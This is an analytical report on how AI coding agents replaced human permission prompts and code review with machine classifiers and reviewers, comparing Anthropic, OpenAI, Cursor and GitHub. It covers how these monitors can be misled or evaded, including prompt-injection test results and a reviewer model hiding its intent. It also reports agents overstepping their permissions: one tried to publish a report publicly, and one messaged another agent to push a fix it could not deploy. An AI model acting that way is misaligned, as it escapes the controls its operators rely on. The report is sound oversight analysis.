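That seems right, though the two kinds of rejection mean different things. A user who turns down a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and can tell Claude what to change, so many of those rejections must be ordinary disagreements about how to build something. Nobody has run a version of the tester study on plans, with a dangerous step hidden among the sensible ones, so the 39% figure measures engagement but doesn't measure how many dangers people catch.

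Plans also take far less time to review. If an agent works for an hour and the user answers a hundred prompts at ten seconds each, checking takes about 22% of the total time. If the user instead spends two minutes reading a plan, checking takes about 3%. That is still more than the 1% Paul Christiano thought people could tolerate, but it gives users much less reason to give up the check.

Claude Code's menu now combines the two approaches. The first option on the usual approval screen accepts the plan and starts the work in auto mode, so a person approves the direction and the classifier checks the individual steps. A plan cannot cover steps the agent improvises later. In one of the incidents inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to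 decide what to do.

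## Automatic approval in rival coding agents

Claude Code's main rivals also cut back their permission prompts: Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent; and Antigravity, Google's editor for working with agents. One of them started more than a year before auto mode existed.

| Date | Product | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | Cursor | Staff announce "YOLO mode", which runs commands without asking |
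| February 2026 | Antigravity | A user who has set commands to run automatically still gets prompts, and asks Google for a mode without any |
| 24 March 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode arrives as an optional preview |
| 23 April 2026 | Codex | Auto-review arrives as an option |
| 29 May 2026 | Cursor | Auto-review arrives, and soon becomes the default for new users |
| 10 July 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes generally available |
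| 7 August 2026 | Codex | A single command-line flag now turns Auto-review on |
| 14 August 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 28 September 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode becomes the default on every plan, with a few exceptions |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each released a machine reviewer within about two months. Cursor, at least, seems to have been watching OpenAI closely. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Auto-review "lets Codex work longer with fewer approvals and safer execution". Five weeks later (VibecodedThis, *Cursor 3.6 Adds Auto-review*), Cursor released a feature with the same name, which it said lets the agent "work for longer with fewer approval prompts and safer execution" (Cursor, *Auto-review Run Mode*). This is strong evidence that Cursor copied OpenAI's feature, but it doesn't show whether Cursor feared losing customers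 without it.

Cursor and Anthropic now give new users a machine reviewer by default. In Codex, approval requests go to the user unless someone turns on Auto-review, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI had less reason to make Auto-review the default, because Codex's ordinary mode prompts for approval much less often than Claude Code's old default did.

### How Codex Auto-review works

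Codex has one setting for what the agent can do, called the sandbox, and another for when it must ask for approval. By default, the sandbox lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks its commands from accessing the network. The operating system enforces both limits. Within them, the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands without asking. It must ask before it writes elsewhere, goes online or uses an outside tool that declares side effects.

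OpenAI recommends this arrangement for folders under version control and read-only mode for others. Users can also choose full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approvals. The command-line flag for this mode has the alias "--yolo".

Auto-review changes only who reviews the agent's requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A second Codex agent receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, which includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands and their results. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also inspect files, though it rarely does.

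Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's updates or the results of its commands. The Codex reviewer receives both, which helps it judge a request but also exposes it to text that an attacker has planted in a web page.

The reviewer assesses how risky the action is and whether the user authorised it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. If the reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the action does not run.

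After a refusal, Codex tells the main agent the reason and instructs it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, end the turn. The user can then approve a refused action for one retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of refusal. In that case, the refusal stands despite the user's approval until the user changes the mode or the policy.

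Actions that stay inside the sandbox do not go to the reviewer. This saves a lot of time, but the agent can also damage the project folder or write faulty code there without prior review.

### What OpenAI measured

A week after the launch, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

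Going from 720 interruptions to three is a 240-fold reduction, in line with OpenAI's general figure of about 200. But the sandbox had already removed the need for most approvals, so even under manual approval a person would have seen only 7% of the actions.

OpenAI also tested the reviewer on dangerous actions, most of them synthetic because its employees' real sessions contain so few. Recall is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches.

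| Test | What OpenAI counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | Share the reviewer also approved | 99.1% |
| Agent goes beyond what the user asked (synthetic) | Share refused | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions: running outside code, leaking secrets, uploading data (synthetic) | Share refused | 99.3% |
| Planted instructions, with deletion and data tampering included | Share refused | 90.2% |
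| MonitoringBench, hard version | Share of runs with at least one refusal | 96.1% |

The 99.1% figure measures convenience, since it shows that the reviewer seldom blocks what people let through, and people let nearly everything through. OpenAI explains the drop from 99.3% to 90.2% by saying that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer about them. That may well be right, but it makes the higher number look better in a way that readers who skip the footnote would miss.

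Daniel Vaughan's blog post about the August release, *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), reports that the reviewer "catches 96.1% of malicious behaviour". The test was more lenient than this wording suggests, because it counted a run as caught if the reviewer refused any action in it, even if the reviewer could have allowed the most harmful step. OpenAI does not report how many of the same actions a person would have stopped, a comparison Anthropic later attempted with its paid testers.

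By late April, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that OpenAI's employees used in the Codex desktop app, and its share was growing. This share overstates how many people use it, because someone who leaves an agent running for hours uses far more tokens than someone who answers approval prompts. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives sample settings from the company's own configuration that turn on Auto-review and require the sandbox. Employees cannot override the sandbox requirement, so these settings bar them from the full-access mode that OpenAI sells.

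Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. Their aim for the "far future", which they say in a footnote may mean late 2026, is still to give agents the same permissions as employees.

A stricter reviewer can also flag harmless actions. Vaughan (2026) reports that on 9 July OpenAI changed its reviewer's instructions to catch more dangerous actions, but withdrew the change after the reviewer began to treat ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft. If that account is accurate, users' impatience can weaken a machine reviewer much as it weakened permission prompts.

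### Cursor's classifier

Cursor's Auto-review puts each command, web request or call to an outside tool through up to three checks. Commands on the user's allowlist run immediately. If an action can run in a sandbox, Cursor runs it there. The rest go to a classifier, which can allow the action, have the agent try another approach, or prompt the user. Cursor describes the mode as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and advises people who want strict control to approve commands themselves.

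The classifier is a small model, chosen for speed because the agent has to wait for it. It can open files before it decides. For example, it may read a Python script that the agent wants to run, because the command alone doesn't show what the script does. According to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from about twelve hours of its developers' sessions, along with synthetic dangerous cases. The engineers also ran the same case repeatedly. If the classifier's decisions were inconsistent, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, they usually took this as a sign that its instructions were too vague.

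In use, Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. Users are interrupted less often than before, when some business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many dangerous actions the classifier catches, so nobody can compare its safety with that of Codex or Claude Code.

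Cursor charges nothing extra for the classifier. OpenAI counts its reviews towards a customer's Codex usage. Anthropic charged for its reviewer until August, ten weeks after Cursor's launch.

### Who wanted fewer prompts

Some of the demand for automatic approval came from users. On 4 December 2024, huangyingw (2024) asked on Cursor's forum for an option to accept every edit and run every command automatically. The user was repeatedly updating and deploying server code, found the loop "very painful", and offered to take the risk. Eighteen days later, a Cursor employee replied that the latest version had a "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"). Users could choose which commands it ran, and by default it blocked destructive ones such as file deletion. Cursor later named its most permissive setting "Run Everything". In October 2025, another user asked in the same thread how to allow "everything"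 and requested that replies not lecture them about security.

Google's users made similar requests, although Google already offered a choice. According to the independent guide *Google Antigravity*, new users choose between several policies when they set up the editor. Google recommends "review-driven development", in which the agent asks before running terminal commands. Under "agent-driven development", the agent always runs them without asking. According to Agentpedia, recent versions also have a separate setting for plans, which lets users review every plan, let the agent decide which ones need review, or skip the reviews entirely.

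Some people who had chosen automatic commands still got approval prompts. In *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), a user on Google's forum reported having tried every relevant setting and an extension designed to accept prompts automatically, and asked for something like Claude Code's bypass mode. Another forum member traced the prompts to a bug and published a patch. In a separate thread, *Auto execution set to "always proceed" does not behave as expected*, a user had attributed the same behaviour to Google's caution. If the forum member who published the patch was right, the prompts were accidental and are not evidence that Google chose to keep human approval despite competition.

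Users' settings are better evidence of what most users want than a few forum posts, and OpenAI found much the same habits as Anthropic. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command that began with "python". One configuration file gave Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

The companies present machine reviewers as a remedy for these habits. OpenAI and Cursor both argue, like Anthropic, that too many prompts make people careless. OpenAI adds that frustrated users move to full access, where nothing enforces the rules. In July, responding to reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, said this happened most often with full access on and Auto-review off (quoted in Willison, 2026). The statement gives no count and conveniently places much of the blame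 on a setting that customers chose, but it fits the companies' argument.

They also argue that approval prompts reduce output. Trębacz and colleagues complain that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. When Anthropic announced Claude Code's new default, it reported that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Prompts would have had to take up a fifth of working time to explain the whole gap, by the same formula that links overhead to speed. But people chose auto mode themselves, and keen users of agents probably produce more pull requests anyway.

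Employers have also pushed for automatic approval. Anthropic says Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Nuro, another customer, runs agents overnight and has engineers review the pull requests in the morning. Permission prompts could work in that arrangement only if someone were available overnight to answer them.

### Users who wanted to keep the prompts

Some Cursor customers who had chosen to approve commands themselves found that the setting had changed. In *Run mode not respected*, Boudreaux reported this as a fault in a June 2026 version. Boudreaux had selected Allowlist, the mode in which Cursor asks the user to approve any command not on their list. The approval prompt for one command had a box labelled "Enable Auto-review", already ticked. Approving the command without unticking the box changed the mode for all later work.

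A Cursor employee replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" towards the new mode. The employee accepted that the design did not make consent clear enough, explained how to turn the suggestion off, and pointed out that Auto-review still checks risky commands.

Another customer, who relied on Allowlist, reported in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* that the agent began running commands without approval on 30 June and that one command deleted a database. The user had since changed the setting back at least ten times. Cursor's staff blamed the ticked box, although one person in the thread could not find any such box. These are users' own reports, and there is no independent account of how the database was deleted.

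Cursor's staff defended the design by saying that most people on Allowlist click "Run" without thinking and that Auto-review is safer for them. The case partly supports this, because a user who kept "a close eye on commands" had apparently missed a ticked box repeatedly. But it is an odd reason to change someone's settings, because Cursor took a habitual click as consent to a lasting change in who approves every command while considering it poor evidence that the user wanted to run even one.

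According to these reports, Cursor steered customers towards automatic approval even though they had asked for the opposite. This also complicates the idea that vendors only gave users what they asked for.

### Anthropic's test against Codex

Anthropic advertised safety in the August announcement of its new default, citing a test that compared its agents with OpenAI's. Vendors would have little reason to do this if only speed mattered in this market. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, did the work, but Anthropic, which makes one of the products compared, paid for it and published the results.

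The test covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of both agents that were publicly available on 17 July and gave them the same browser tools, which it had built.

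| Agent | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents this as evidence for auto mode, but Claude did almost as well when nothing checked its actions. Without those checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The drop to zero under auto mode could easily be chance. The results are much better evidence that these Claude models resist planted instructions on their own. The protections made a larger difference in Codex, where attacks succeeded about 70% less often under Auto-review than under full access. However, full access also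 removes the sandbox, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the reviewer.

Several design choices could have affected the gap between the companies. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. This might have made them more likely to fool its successors, or Anthropic might have trained those successors to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7. The shared browser tools lacked the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions. For some calls to outside tools, Codex requests a review only if the tool's labels or the user's settings require approval, so its score may depend on how Trajectory Labs labelled the browser tools, which Anthropic doesn't report.

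Zero successful attacks in 720 runs also does not mean that auto mode is immune. The runs repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so they were not 720 independent attacks. Even if one scenario in 25 could defeat the system, a sample of 72 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Willison, who has written about prompt injection for years, said he "would love to believe" Anthropic's results. Later in August, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

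OpenAI's product has also changed since the test. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results came out, and that the new version could change the results. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) dates a patch with "safer automatic-review defaults" to 5 August, two days before Anthropic's announcement. This may or may not be the update Anthropic meant.

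Both companies therefore had commercial and public reasons to improve their safeguards that summer. But every mode in the comparison ran without human approval, so customers could learn which agent was safer to run unsupervised but not whether having a person check its actions would be safer still.

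## Human code review at Anthropic and OpenAI

Where permission prompts are gone, people mainly check agents' work by reviewing pull requests. If the competitiveness objection is right, machines will take over that review too once agents write more code than people can read. Anthropic reached that stage in 2026. In March it left code approval to people, and in November it began selling a tool that can approve some pull requests itself.

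### From every change to critical changes

Anthropic released Code Review on 9 March. The tool sends a team of agents to look for bugs in each pull request and posts what they find. But approving the code was "still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

Human code review at Anthropic was often quick. Each engineer was producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and the company admitted that many pull requests were only skimmed. Before Anthropic used an AI review tool, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, compared with 54% with the tool. Some of the pull requests without comments needed none, because a small change may contain nothing to flag. The tool's agents found issues in only 31% of pull requests under 50 lines. But they found issues in 84% of those over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, so people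 had presumably been approving a fair number of bugs.

Each review Anthropic sold took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25, roughly the same as ten minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. At that price, the main selling point was a more thorough review rather than lower costs.

By July, the Claude Code team no longer had a person read every change. In an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat Wu explained how this happened. At first, people reviewed everything. Over more than six months, the team identified files where the automated reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues" and stopped human review of those. For the most critical code, engineers known as code owners still had to read and approve every change to their area. Claude did the whole review for what Wu called the outer layers of the product. Wu said the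 general aim was for humans not to need to be in the loop.

This was more careful than simply switching off human review, and it fits the innocent explanation that people check less because their checks find less. The weak point is the 100% figure, because a team can count only the issues that someone has found, and once people stop reading a file, they stop finding the issues that the machine reviewer missed. Incidents reveal some of those issues. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set that every later version of the reviewer has to pass without getting worse.

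In August, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, reported in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Clinton made an economic argument that review had to speed up too: "Otherwise it becomes a formula for bottlenecks (Amdahl's Law)." Gwern's argument rests on the same law. If an engineer used to spend 10% of the week reviewing colleagues' code, reviewing eight times as much at the same speed would take 80%.

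Anthropic automated most code reviews while "reserving human review for regulated or truly critical code". Clinton also describes human engineers as "owning final approval", which is consistent with that policy only if an engineer can approve code without reviewing it.

People have also given up some approvals at the planning stage. Claude assesses the security risk of a proposed project, and if it rates the risk low enough, the team can approve its own project.

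Clinton defends the change partly by estimating that the new automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But those bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so the estimate covers only cases where the old process failed. Clinton gives no figure for bugs that people caught but the automated checks would have missed.

Anthropic was still giving its customers more conservative guidance that month. It told them in its documentation that Code Review's findings neither approve nor block a pull request, and in a training course it called for a setting that requires a code owner's approval before a merge.

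### One change in the October process

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 15 October 2026) describes the team's full process. By then Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code, and the team had moved most of the work of reading code for review to machines.

Suppose an engineer asks Claude on Slack to fix an unresponsive button in the desktop app. Claude writes the fix, runs the tests, builds the app and runs a linter, a program that scans code for common mistakes. For a visual change, it may also compare a screenshot with the design. A second agent then reads the change without seeing the conversation that produced it. All this happens before there is a pull request for a colleague to see.

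Opening the pull request starts mandatory automated checks, including tests on each platform the product supports. A failure blocks the merge. Meanwhile, several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. Findings that survive the vote appear on the pull request in order of severity. A separate review checks for security problems. On this team, open findings from either review also block the merge.

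Next, a classifier rates how risky the change is and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. A fix to a single button could well need no human approval, but changes to some parts of the codebase always need it, whatever the classifier's rating.

The change then joins a merge queue, where the checks run again on the latest version of the code with the change added. This catches changes that work separately but break something together. After the merge, the new code usually sits behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use the new code first, then customers who have chosen the newest version, then everyone else. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can turn off the flag, fix the fault or take the change back out of the code.

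Machine review can also take too much time. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, and that human can be the author. In ordinary code review, the purpose of approval is to have someone other than the author look at the change. Under the team's goal, the engineer who asked Claude to fix the button can be the only person who sees the fix.

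To track its progress, the team measures how many human approvals and comments pull requests get, and how long each one waits for a person. It also tracks the rates of reverts and incidents as guardrails. According to Wang, if these rise, the team hasn't saved any human time, because people are spending it on repairs instead of reviews.

### The growth in merges

The pressure on reviewers comes from the volume of changes. Anthropic (2026) reported merging an average of about 2,500 changes a day into its main codebase in May and over 30,000 a day by September. At ten minutes per change, reviewing them all would take about 52 people working eight hours a day at the May rate and about 625 at the September rate.

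The growth was probably less steep than it appears from those two numbers. Anthropic also published a daily chart, which *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes in detail.

| Time in 2026 | Changes merged per day (approximate, except the last) |
|---|---|
| January, weekdays | 1,000 |
| Late May, weekdays | 3,000 |
| Mid-July, weekdays | 6,000 to 8,000 |
| End of July, labelled "Quiet week" | Under 1,000 |
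| Mid-August | Over 10,000 |
| Early September | 17,000 |
| 9 September, the peak | 30,401 |

Anthropic therefore seems to have compared an average for May with something close to the busiest day in September. Merges grew about sevenfold from the May average to early September, compared with twelvefold by the company's figures. Between late May and mid-July, the company also moved from ordinary pull requests to "change requests" in a new in-house system. If engineers and agents split their work into smaller pieces in the new system, some of the growth in merges came from smaller changes rather than more work.

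Merges fell by more than 80% in the quiet week, although the agents were still available. If they fell because staff were away, people were apparently still starting the work or deciding when it was finished, even if they had stopped reading most of the code.

Willison guesses that stronger models were a key factor in the growth, and the steepest growth came after several model releases. Anthropic now considers its bottleneck to have moved to the systems that store, build and test code, because it built them for a human pace of work.

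### What the revert rate can miss

Wang's main evidence that the review process works comes from Claude Code, which has a separate codebase. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests there more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

A lower share does not necessarily mean fewer bad changes. If merges grow by a factor m and the reverted share falls by a fraction f, the number of reverts changes by a factor of

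m(1 − f)

If merges doubled and the share reverted fell by 40%, there were about a fifth more reverts in September than in June. Anthropic says "more than" for both figures, so the true number could be somewhat higher or lower, but after a doubling of merges, the number of reverts falls only if the share drops by more than half. Whether the share or the number matters more depends on how much harm each bad change does, and additional good changes don't reduce the harm to users who hit a bug.

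The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to review. Small changes are less likely to break something than large ones, so many more small fixes would lower the share even if risky changes went wrong as often as before. The models that write the code also improved over the same months, so Wang's figures can't separate the effect of better review from that of better code.

Some faults never lead to a revert. Engineers can deal with a bad change by turning off a flag or adding a second change to repair it, and the team's process encourages both. A change also counts as a success if it contains an undiscovered security hole, or if it works today but will be hard to modify next year. Faults that take time to appear make the later months look better, because a change from September has had less time to go wrong than one from June. The incident rate, the other guardrail, captures some of these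 faults, but only after they have caused damage.

These gaps matter more than usual because the team is trying to minimise human review subject to the guardrails. If a reviewer mainly helps by noticing designs that will cause trouble in two years, removing that reviewer saves time and leaves the revert rate unchanged, so the team's measures show only a gain. The team could keep removing such reviewers for a long time before either guardrail showed a problem.

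### What people still check

According to paddo's summary of the October process, a person must still approve changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the automated tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. These restrictions are sensible because a faulty updater could leave customers unable to receive the repair, and an agent that could freely edit the tests could weaken the checks on its own work. A code owner must also approve every change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model.

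Anthropic relies partly on audits to check code that machines approve. It records each automated approval and the reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards the riskier changes. Clinton does not give the size of the sample. Anthropic can use these audits to estimate how often the machine reviewer makes mistakes, and can then move some code back to human review. The audits do little to stop any particular bad change, because they take place after it has been approved.

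New machine reviewers start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where they can only post comments for a person to approve. Clinton's team also tries to slip malicious changes past them. These precautions take human time, which is some evidence that Anthropic isn't dropping human review as fast as it could.

One incident at Anthropic shows the value of human review at the end of the process. An agent that investigates alerts from the company's live systems can read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it cannot deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged a second Claude agent over Slack on its own initiative and asked that agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt.

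Neither agent needed to break into anything. The first agent's permissions looked safe, and nobody had considered that an agent allowed to post messages could use them to get another agent to act for it. Clinton concluded that a company must count an agent's access to other agents as part of that agent's own access. That closes this gap, but a person had to find it first. If the same fix went through the Claude Code team's process today and the classifier put it in the lowest tier, only machine reviewers would check it before it was merged.

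### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI was running a machine reviewer on every internal pull request before Anthropic launched Code Review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (December 2025) gave much the same reason for it: agents quickly produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly. The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code to check a suspected problem. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

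OpenAI deliberately made this reviewer less sensitive than it could have been. Developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs if its comments were more reliable. The company wants comments that maximise

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of human checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

The formula includes the cost of human checking because a person is supposed to read each comment and decide what to do about it. That person may still catch a bug that the AI reviewer misses. If a company instead merges a change because the AI reviewer found nothing, any missed bugs go straight into the code. A reviewer tuned to help people may therefore miss too many bugs to replace them.

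Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. They describe the AI reviewer as a support tool that does not replace careful judgment. OpenAI's stated position therefore resembles Anthropic's in March, but they don't say how many of OpenAI's pull requests a person still reads, so there is no way to tell how much its practice has changed.

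Authors at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud and 53% for those written by people. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is about as effective on both. The difference could mean that the reviewer's comments on Codex's code are slightly worse, or that people are less careful with code they didn't write.

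### Claude reviewing Claude

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March, one commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, objected that Claude would both write and review the code, and thought this failed even a minimum safety standard. Clinton in effect answers this objection by pointing out that each of Anthropic's review agents has a narrow task, and claims that the agents therefore "do not share biases and blindspots".

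OpenAI's research gives some reason to doubt this. Its code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex, and its performance dropped faster on the Codex code when it had less time to think. Bugs in Codex's code may simply be harder to spot, but the result would also fit a model that tends to miss its own kinds of mistake. The test may even understate the problem, because OpenAI built it from an earlier reviewing model's comments that people had confirmed, so it could not include bugs that both models miss.

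The developer who blogs as paddo added a second review by a model from another company. Between 20 September and 27 October, Codex, Grok or Gemini performed 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the software counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files.

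The numbers are rough, as paddo concedes. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single large pull request supplied 12 of the 29 reviews. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, and some code changed between the two reviews. The logs also lack a second review by Claude, which would be the most useful comparison because any second reader finds things the first one missed. In separate tests, though, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one task in all four runs, while a Gemini model passed them every time. Clinton's claim needs this kind of test, and paddo's small sample points against it.

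### Whether anyone needs to understand the code

Wang lists two purposes for code review, finding problems before release and giving the team a shared understanding of the code. Machines can take over finding problems without helping the team understand the code.

The Claude Code team's view of the second purpose attracted much of the outside attention. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlighted the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, and reported that other developers were testing the idea. Thariq Shihipar, another member of the team, had similarly told Willison in July that a codebase may be the only full description of what a program does, because no one knows every branch of it.

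No one person understands all of a large program, and that was true long before AI. Traditionally, though, somebody on the team had written each part and somebody else had read it. Code owners preserve this practice for Claude Code's core. In the outer layers, where Claude writes and reviews the code, there may be parts that no person has read.

The loss would show up when something goes wrong, because an engineer called in at night to repair unfamiliar code would have to ask Claude to explain it and would struggle to notice if the explanation was wrong. The audits depend on the same knowledge, since a person who doesn't know how a component should behave can't easily judge whether a machine was right to approve a change to it. Shihipar said that for complicated changes, authors sometimes prepare an explanation for colleagues to read before they review. This helps only where a colleague still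 has to review the change.

### Machine approval as a product

Anthropic began offering its customers a version of this arrangement on 23 November. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents: Code Review, which looks for bugs; PR Steward, which fixes failed checks and responds to review comments; and Claude Approvals, which can approve routine changes if the customer's policy allows it. The stated goal is to "ship code as fast as teams write it". Approvals is still in beta, and Anthropic has a financial interest in its success because customers who replace human review with Claude pay for more use of Claude.

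With all three switched on, Claude can write a change, find problems in it, fix them and approve the result. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, assures developers that they still set the standard for merging. They set it in advance, through a policy file and the project's merge settings, so a person approves a rule about changes but may not approve any individual change.

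The policy gives each part of the code a number of "seats", the number of people who must approve a change. Billing code might have two. The author can fill a seat, so if there is only one, nobody else has to look at the change. If there are no seats, a bot's pull request can merge without any person having seen it. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes both cases. It also explains that a rule letting Claude approve a change does not by itself start a review, so Claude can approve code that nothing has reviewed unless the customer also requires Code Review to pass first.

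Customers can begin in observe mode, which shows what the policy would decide without enforcing it. The command that has Claude open and look after a pull request does not commit changes to the policy folder, so a person has to commit those separately. But anyone who can merge a policy file into the main code can turn Approvals on, unless the organisation's owner has disabled it.

Osmani, who later helped write the October account, warned in June that a solo developer with no users and a team with a ten-year-old application have different problems to solve (*Agentic Code Review*, published under the name addyo). The Claude Code team tests its changes on Anthropic's own staff and can switch many of them off within minutes. A customer who can do neither can still set the number of seats to zero.

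## Review of agent-written code outside the AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI build the agents they use, so how they review code may not be typical. Outside the laboratories, most of the evidence comes from GitHub, where many companies and open-source projects keep their code. For public projects, anyone can look up who commented on a pull request, who approved it and how long it took to merge.

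### How background agents move the check

GitHub sells a background agent called Copilot cloud agent, formerly Copilot coding agent. A developer gives it a task and turns to something else. The agent opens a pull request, adds its changes and requests a review, as GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains. The developer can ask for changes in a comment or finish the code by hand. OpenAI's Codex in the cloud, Cognition's Devin, Google's Jules and Cursor's cloud agents work in much the same way. A developer who might have answered a hundred permission prompts during a task now receives one request for review.

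GitHub added two safeguards to that request. It treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so the project's automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, do not run on Copilot's code until a person clicks a button. And if a project requires approvals, the developer who asked Copilot for the change cannot give one, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

In 2026 GitHub let customers bypass both requirements. Since March, administrators have been able to let the workflows run without approval, because waiting for it "slows down the feedback loop" (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). In August, GitHub (2026) extended its AI reviewer to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Since September, the AI reviewer's approval can count towards the number a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot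 code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The workflow setting and AI approval are both off by default, which makes GitHub more cautious than Anthropic and Cursor, which changed the default for new users.

Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. GitHub lists that developer as the author of the pull request, so the record may show no review even if the developer read the agent's code carefully before merging it. Any study that counts reviews can therefore miss some that took place.

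### How many agent pull requests nobody reviews

Several of the studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. Its most-used part covers 33,596 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that 61% of these had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI tools, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

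Without a baseline, those numbers can't show that human oversight has collapsed. When Duma and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects, they found almost no difference.

| Same projects only | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

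People were about as likely to review an agent's work as a colleague's, but 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The other comments included detailed criticism but also remarks like "thanks", so even the 30% overstates how often somebody examined the code.

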